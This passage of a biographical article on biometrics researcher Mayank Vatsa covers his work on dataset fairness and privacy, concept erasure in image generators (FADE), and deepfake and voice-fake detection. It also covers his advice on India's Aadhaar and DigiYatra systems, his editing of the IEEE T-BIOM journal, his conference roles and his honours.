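| DiveFace | 1.66 | 5 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Disguised Faces in the Wild | 0.00 | 6 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Plastic surgery database | 0.00 | 5 | 0 | 0.28 |

The last two are datasets that Vatsa and Singh had helped build in Delhi. Disguised Faces in the Wild has full marks for privacy, although it includes many easily recognized celebrities, because the score counts only what annotations reveal and the dataset has none of the listed ones. The top-ranked dataset is from Meta, the employer of three of the authors. The authors state that staff and students at IIT Jodhpur ran all the experiments on the institute's own servers. The Meta dataset leads because it was the only one to meet all three compliance conditions, which outsiders can check.

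Mittal and colleagues describe what they call a fairness-privacy paradox. An auditor needs to know people's sex, age and ethnicity to measure fairness, but each label compromises the privacy of the person it describes. Publishing only totals for a whole dataset would protect individuals, but the usual methods of testing a model for fairness need a label on every image. Artificial faces only partly solve the problem, because the generators that make them learn from large collections of real faces and sometimes reproduce them. The right to removal is also limited, because deleting a photograph from a dataset does not change any model that has already learned from it.

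### Erasing a concept without its neighbors

Retraining a large model for every removal would cost too much, so researchers try to edit the trained model instead. Vatsa's group has mostly worked on removing concepts from image generators, rather than one person's photographs. The usual difficulty is that removing one concept also affects similar ones, so a generator edited to remove golden retrievers tends to draw other retrievers badly too.

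*Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (Thakral, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) presents FADE, a method that tries to protect these neighbors. To find them, the software generates pictures of every candidate concept, converts each picture into a list of numbers with an image encoder, and averages the lists for each concept. It then selects the concepts whose averages point in the direction most similar to the target's. The main tests used the five nearest.

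A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, so what it "knows" about a concept lies in its predictions of the noise. FADE trains small add-on matrices to change those predictions while the original weights stay fixed. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, two thin matrices of 1,000 by 4 would need only 8,000 new numbers in place of a million. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three quantities:

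$$L_{er} = \max\Big(0,\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x\in A}\lVert \epsilon^{*}_{t}-\epsilon_x\rVert^2 - \operatorname*{mean}_{x\in D_u}\lVert \epsilon^{*}_{t}-\epsilon_x\rVert^2 + \delta\Big)$$

$$L_{guid} = \lVert \epsilon^{*}_{t}-\epsilon_{null}\rVert^2, \qquad L_{adj} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x\in A}\lVert \epsilon^{*}_{x}-\epsilon_x\rVert^2$$

*ε* is the original model's noise prediction and *ε\** is the edited model's. *t* is the target concept, *A* is the set of protected neighbors, and *D_u* is the set of pictures of the target. The erasing loss, *L_er*, moves the prediction for the target away from its old value and towards the neighbors, until the gap between the two distances reaches the margin *δ*. The guidance loss moves the target's prediction towards an empty, neutral concept. The adjacency loss penalizes any change in the predictions for the neighbors.

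The table gives results for erasing the Welsh springer spaniel from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator from 2022. Balance is the harmonic mean of the other two figures, so a method that does badly on either one scores low.

| Method | Target erased (%) | Neighbors kept (%) | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 100.0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| ESD | 100.0 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| UCE | 98.2 | 41.8 | 58.8 |
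| SPM | 57.8 | 65.1 | 61.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 63.0 | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| FADE | 99.6 | 92.6 | 96.0 |

FADE scored between 94.6 and 98.6 on all nine dogs, flowers and birds in this set of tests. When the team left out the adjacency loss, the share of neighbors kept fell from 92.6% to 80.2%, and erasure of the target fell much further, from 99.6% to 25.4%. The adjacency loss evidently helps erase the target as well as protect its neighbors. In a separate test on prompts that tend to produce nudity, FADE cut the number of exposed body parts by 87.9%.

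Software classifiers judged the spaniel pictures. Forty people rated the results for the same nine concepts less favorably, giving FADE a balance score of 59.5 and the runner-up, Concept Ablation, 49.4. Most people cannot tell a Welsh springer from a Brittany spaniel, which may explain some of the drop, but the human scores still make the improvement look more modest. FADE is also an add-on, so anyone can run Stable Diffusion's public original weights without it and still generate the spaniel.

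*Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion* (2025), a companion paper by the same five authors, deals with erasing several concepts one after another. The IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's national AI program, chose IIT Jodhpur for a machine unlearning project in 2024 and a deepfake detection project, Saakshya, in 2025. Its announcements name the institute but not the researchers. The FADE paper acknowledges the mission's support, which connects Vatsa to the unlearning funding but not to Saakshya.

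### Tracing a deepfake's history

Someone making a deepfake can use several programs in turn, for example swapping a face with one and then altering the result with another. Thakral, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *DeePhyNet*, call this sequence the deepfake's phylogeny, after the biological term for a line of descent. Their system decides whether a video is fake, identifies the programs that made it, and works out their order. An investigator could use the order to link videos made by the same process.

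Recovering the order is harder than spotting a fake, because each program rewrites pixels that held traces of the one before. There are also more possible answers, since four programs, each used at most once, allow 12 ordered pairs and 24 ordered triples. The team built DeePhyV2, a database of 8,960 fake videos made with four generation techniques, including diffusion models. It reports that DeePhyNet had the best overall results on the three tasks. DeePhyNet would probably have the same trouble with a program outside the database that the group's 2019 detector had with unfamiliar attacks.

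In India, a voice-fake detector trained on English recordings has to handle many other languages. Ranjan, Vatsa and Singh (2025), in *IndicFake Meets SAFARI-LLM*, assembled 4.2 million audio samples, about 7,350 hours, in English and 17 Indian languages. Their detector, SAFARI-LLM, combines features from Whisper, a speech recognition model, which capture mostly what the speaker says, with features from a multilingual version of HuBERT, which capture how the recording sounds. It passes the merged features to LLaMA-7B, a language model adapted to the task with small add-on matrices like FADE's.

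The detector outperformed 14 others. After training on English, it was right 94.2% of the time on Japanese recordings and 84.5% on Chinese ones, in two older datasets. It can therefore work across languages, though these results don't measure how well it would do between, say, Hindi and Tamil. Fakes are also much rarer in ordinary traffic than in test sets. If 100 of 10,000 recordings were fake and the detector was right 84.5% of the time on both kinds, it would catch about 84 fakes and wrongly flag more than 1,500 genuine recordings.

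### Aadhaar, DigiYatra and "Responsible AI for All"

Vatsa has also advised the government on national biometric systems. Aadhaar links an identity number to a resident's fingerprints, irises and face. According to the career listing, he sat on the biometric standards subcommittee of the authority that runs Aadhaar, and on the Indian Biometrics Standards Committee. A short biography also lists work on biometric standards for other online government services. That biography and IIT Jodhpur's profile both name him as a contributor to DigiYatra, which lets passengers pass airport checkpoints by showing their face, but neither describes what he did.

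The profile also lists "Responsible AI for All", a policy initiative of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. Tanya Aggarwal, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, describes NITI Aayog's 2021 document on responsible AI as mainly about face recognition. In November 2022, NITI Aayog published a paper on how to apply its responsible AI principles to face recognition.

Critics of these schemes object that nobody can replace a face or fingerprint after a leak, and that consent means little when refusing means losing a welfare payment or a place in the faster queue. In 2018 the Supreme Court of India upheld Aadhaar for welfare benefits but struck down the provision that had let private companies demand it. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, has objected that DigiYatra's operator is a private foundation not subject to the country's freedom of information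 law. The government replies that DigiYatra is voluntary, that passengers' data stays on their own phones, and that airports delete what they receive within a day of departure. Those safeguards would limit the damage from a leak, but travelers at a busy gate may still not know what they are agreeing to, and without independent inspection the public cannot verify that airports delete the data.

Vatsa has published his remarks on such questions in co-authored papers, so the views are shared. He, Singh and Ratha wrote in *Trustworthy AI* in November 2020 that surveillance systems make individuals and society safer but that weak security opens the systems to abuse. The 2023 dataset paper recommends institutional approval for any dataset of people and notes that future laws may require explicit consent. It also warns that privacy laws and proposed AI laws can place conflicting demands on researchers.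 The paper's discussion of these issues concerns research data, and it does not apply its tests to Aadhaar or DigiYatra.

The 2025 DeePhyNet paper describes deepfakes as a serious threat to public trust and the stability of society. The career listing mentions a panel at a G20 conference on crime and security in the age of AI but does not record what he said. *Trustworthy AI* comes closest to discussing catastrophic risk. It quotes a definition of AI safety as preventing harm to humanity and a definition of AI ethics that includes superintelligence, but does not estimate either danger.

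## The IEEE Biometrics Council, journal editing and honours, 2015 to 2026

Vatsa has also helped run the journals and conferences where biometrics researchers publish, mostly through the IEEE Biometrics Council. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional body with separate societies for fields such as computing and signal processing. Biometrics draws on several of these fields, and the Council promotes and coordinates work on it across IEEE. The Council also supports conferences, gives awards and publishes research.

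The IEEE Biometrics Council's presidents come from its member societies. Under its 2021 call for nominations, the winning candidate would serve one year as president-elect and then two years as president. Several vice presidents each oversee one area, such as education or publications. Vatsa was vice president for publications from 2015 to 2018, and Richa Singh later held the same post. In 2015 the Council did not yet publish its own research journal.

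### A journal for biometrics

Researchers at the time sent their biometrics papers to broader journals, some of which ran special issues on the subject. Nalini Ratha, Vatsa's collaborator on adversarial attacks, helped edit two of these issues, for IEEE journals on cybernetics and on information forensics, according to a biography from the IEEE Biometrics Council. A special issue appears only once, so researchers could not count on one when their work was ready.

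A biography of Vatsa on the website of the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, credits him with leading the effort to start the journal *IEEE Transactions on Biometrics, Behavior, and Identity Science* (T-BIOM). He wrote its opening editorial, published in January 2019, with Mark Nixon of the University of Southampton, a former president of the Council whose team pioneered the recognition of people by the way they walk. The editorial supports the view that Vatsa had a central role, though it doesn't show how he and his colleagues divided the work.

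In *Editorial Introducing the IEEE Transactions on Biometrics, Behavior, and Identity Science*, Vatsa and Nixon (2019) justify the journal by pointing to the growth of government identity programs. They cite Aadhaar, the FBI's Next Generation Identification system, the US Office of Biometric Identity Management and Canada's border agency as evidence that biometrics is useful for managing identity. The size of these programs is a good reason to study the technology closely, but it doesn't show whether they work equally well for everyone enrolled in them.

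The journal published work on that question in its first issue, including a study of demographic effects in eleven commercial face recognition systems (dblp, *IEEE Transactions on Biometrics, Behavior, and Identity Science, Volume 1*, 2019). In 2023 the journal's best paper award went to a paper comparing face recognition algorithms and examining how well researchers can measure race bias (IEEE Biometrics Council, 2023).

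Besides biometrics, the journal covers the two other subjects in its name: "behavior", which the IEEE Biometrics Council's *About IEEE T-BIOM* defines as movements typical of one person, and "identity science", the body of knowledge behind the applications. It also accepts papers on security, technical standards, forensics and healthcare. Its first volume had 23 papers, on subjects that included signatures, finger knuckles, smartphone use and the detection of pain in newborn babies, which involves analyzing behavior without trying to identify anyone.

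The second issue, in April 2019, included the paper by Vatsa, Singh, Ratha and others on Disguised Faces in the Wild, the dataset behind their 2018 competition. A 2024 issue, published while Ratha was editor-in-chief, included a paper by Vatsa and Singh on disguised faces in low-resolution images. Editors and officers often publish in journals they help run, and journals normally ask someone without a stake in the paper to handle it.

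Other researchers cite the journal fairly often. Its CiteScore for 2023 was 10.9, meaning that its papers from 2020 to 2023 were cited an average of 10.9 times over those four years. It scored 2.057 on another measure, which adjusts for differences in citation rates between fields and on which an average journal scores about 1. The journal received its first impact factor, 5.0, in June 2025, according to the IEEE Biometrics Council's *T-BIOM* news page. An impact factor covers citations in a single year to papers from the previous two years, so it is usually lower than a CiteScore. A few heavily cited papers can raise both averages.

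### From Bowyer to Nixon, and Vatsa's present title

The first editor-in-chief was Kevin Bowyer of the University of Notre Dame. An editor-in-chief recruits associate editors and assigns each submission to one of them, who finds reviewers, weighs their reports and recommends a decision. When the IEEE Biometrics Council (2022) wanted an editor for its newsletter, it asked for someone who could keep the editorial cycle on time and attract respected experts to the board.

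Ratha succeeded Bowyer in July 2021 for a three-year term. On leaving, Ratha wrote in *Message From the Editor-in-Chief* (2024) that the quality of papers had risen consistently because the journal selected top-reviewed papers from the main biometrics conferences. Under such an arrangement, the people who review and choose papers for a conference also influence what the journal later publishes.

Nixon took over in July 2024, according to the IEEE Biometrics Council's *Professor Emeritus Mark Nixon Joins Us As EIC TBIOM* (2024), and is due to serve until June 2027. In November 2025 the journal began accepting position papers, short arguments about the technology, policy or ethics of biometrics. In August 2026 it was calling for papers for special issues on recognizing people from the air and on large, general-purpose AI models for identifying people. On November 10, 2026 the Council invited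 nominations for Nixon's successor, with a deadline of December 12.

Vatsa is one of Nixon's deputies. IIT Jodhpur calls him Co-Editor-in-Chief, while a career listing calls him Associate Editor-in-Chief. The IEEE Biometrics Council's *2024 IEEE TBIOM Best Editor and Reviewer Awards Announced* (2024) names Nixon as editor-in-chief and Vatsa and Arun Ross as "co-EiCs", but Ross's biography in the Council's election results (2025) calls him "Associate Editor-in-Chief". The two titles therefore seem to refer to the same post, ranking below Nixon's.

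Vatsa held the post by the time of the 2024 awards, after Nixon had taken over. *Introduction of New Associate Editors in Chief* (2022) had welcomed only Stephanie Schuckers and Chang Wen Chen to the role in April 2022. In May 2026 the IEEE Biometrics Council's *TBIOM 2026 Outstanding AE and Reviewer Awards* (2026) again listed Vatsa as a co-editor-in-chief, now with Hu Han and Tal Hassner, who had won the associate editor award in 2024. The deputies help choose the journal's best associate editors and reviewers, based on effort, efficiency, timeliness and the board's ratings.

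### Other journals and conferences

Vatsa has also been an area or associate editor of two journals with a wider scope, *Pattern Recognition* and *Information Fusion*. *Information Fusion* specializes in combining evidence from several sources, the subject of his doctorate. Associate editors do not usually make the final decision on a paper, but which reviewers they choose and how they weigh conflicting reports can determine the outcome.

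Computer science researchers often publish their main results at conferences, so these matter as much as journals. Area chairs do much the same work as associate editors, but for a batch of papers and to a fixed deadline. Program chairs appoint the area chairs and make the final decision on which papers to accept. General chairs are responsible for the whole event, including its venue and budget.

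Vatsa was program co-chair of the International Conference on Biometrics in 2013 and of the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) in 2014. In 2021 he held the same role at conferences on face and gesture recognition (FG) and video surveillance (AVSS). He was general co-chair of IJCB in 2020. He has also been an area chair at CVPR, ICCV and ECCV, the three leading computer vision conferences, and a senior area chair at AAAI, a large general AI conference.

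The same few people often hold these posts together. At IJCB 2020, Vatsa was general co-chair, and Singh and Ratha were program co-chairs. At FG 2021, Singh was a general chair and Vatsa a program co-chair. Conferences normally keep chairs from handling papers by their close collaborators, and these rules matter more when the chairs are frequent co-authors.

### Two fellowships for secure recognition

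Two professional bodies made Vatsa a fellow in 2022. The International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR) elected him "for contributions in secure biometric recognition", according to its fellows list. The association names new fellows every two years. Vatsa was one of 21 in 2022, and the only one listed under India. The IAPR had elected Singh in 2018 for work on face recognition and pattern classification, and Ratha and Nixon in 2008. Vatsa's citation mentions only research, while some other fellows' citations also mention service to the association.

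IEEE named Vatsa a fellow with a nearly identical citation, "for contributions to secure biometric recognition" (IEEE, 2022). The Board of Directors gives this rank for an extraordinary record in any of IEEE's fields, and the number of new fellows each year may not exceed 0.1% of the voting members. IEEE named 311 fellows that year (IEEE, 2022).

The shared wording fits Vatsa's research on disguises, masks and adversarial attacks at IIIT-Delhi. It fits his work on biased datasets less well, and most of his papers on machine unlearning came later. His 2018 Swarnajayanti Fellowship covered more of his research, as it was for a project on both robustness and fairness.

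### An award for service

The IEEE Biometrics Council gave Vatsa its Meritorious Service Award in 2023, the year Bowyer received its Leadership Award. The service award recognizes work on behalf of the field, such as founding a journal or organizing conferences. Candidates must have been active in the council's fields of interest for more than 15 years and cannot be current members of its executive committee. They cannot nominate themselves, and a nominator must submit a two-page statement on the candidate's service and find three referees. One committee then recommends a winner to another, and the winner receives a plaque and $1,000.

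Vatsa had by then been a Council officer for years, and the Council knew his work at first hand. The prize is therefore good evidence of how colleagues regard his service, though not an independent assessment of it. The Council had also given its 2021 dissertation award to his former student Akshay Agarwal.

### Recognition from industry and newer academies

Two further awards came from outside the academic societies. Vatsa and Singh shared one of them, a Nasscom AI Gamechangers award for 2023–24, which IIT Jodhpur says was for research on face recognition and deepfakes. Nasscom is the trade association of India's technology industry, and the award honors uses of AI as well as research.

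In 2024 Vatsa received the Shakti Mentor Award from the Google News Initiative, Google's program for supporting journalism. IIT Jodhpur's *Faculty Achievements* also lists the award. Shakti was a fact-checking collective that the initiative supported during India's general election that year, so the award was probably for helping journalists check suspected deepfakes.

Vatsa is also a fellow of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association, a non-profit academic body incorporated in Hong Kong in 2021. The association had more than 2,000 fellows by November 2025 (Purdue University, 2025). At the rate it named fellows in 2022, IEEE would take more than six years to name that many, from a membership of several hundred thousand. The comparison is rough because the association may draw its fellows from researchers everywhere.

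His biographies also list membership of the "National Academy of AI (USA)", in full the National Academy of Artificial Intelligence (NAAI). It is separate from the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, engineering and medicine. The University of Florida's *Celebrated researcher Juan Gilbert awarded NAAI membership* (2026) describes it as an international scientific organization that promotes AI research and collaboration. A report on the NAAI's 2026 annual meeting by Sina (2026), a Chinese news site, lists Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal reasoning in AI, among three winners of the academy's main award. An academic committee assesses candidates for the award, and a governing council approves them.

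NAAI elects members on broad grounds. Its secretariat attributed Gilbert's election partly to "sustained contributions to the advancement of artificial intelligence". The academy had cited "outstanding academic contributions" when it elected a quantum computing specialist, according to USC Dornsife's *Daniel Lidar* (2025). Many senior researchers would meet such a description, and these announcements mention no limit on numbers. Membership is therefore weaker evidence of Vatsa's standing than the IEEE fellowship, which has a published cap and a citation for specific work.
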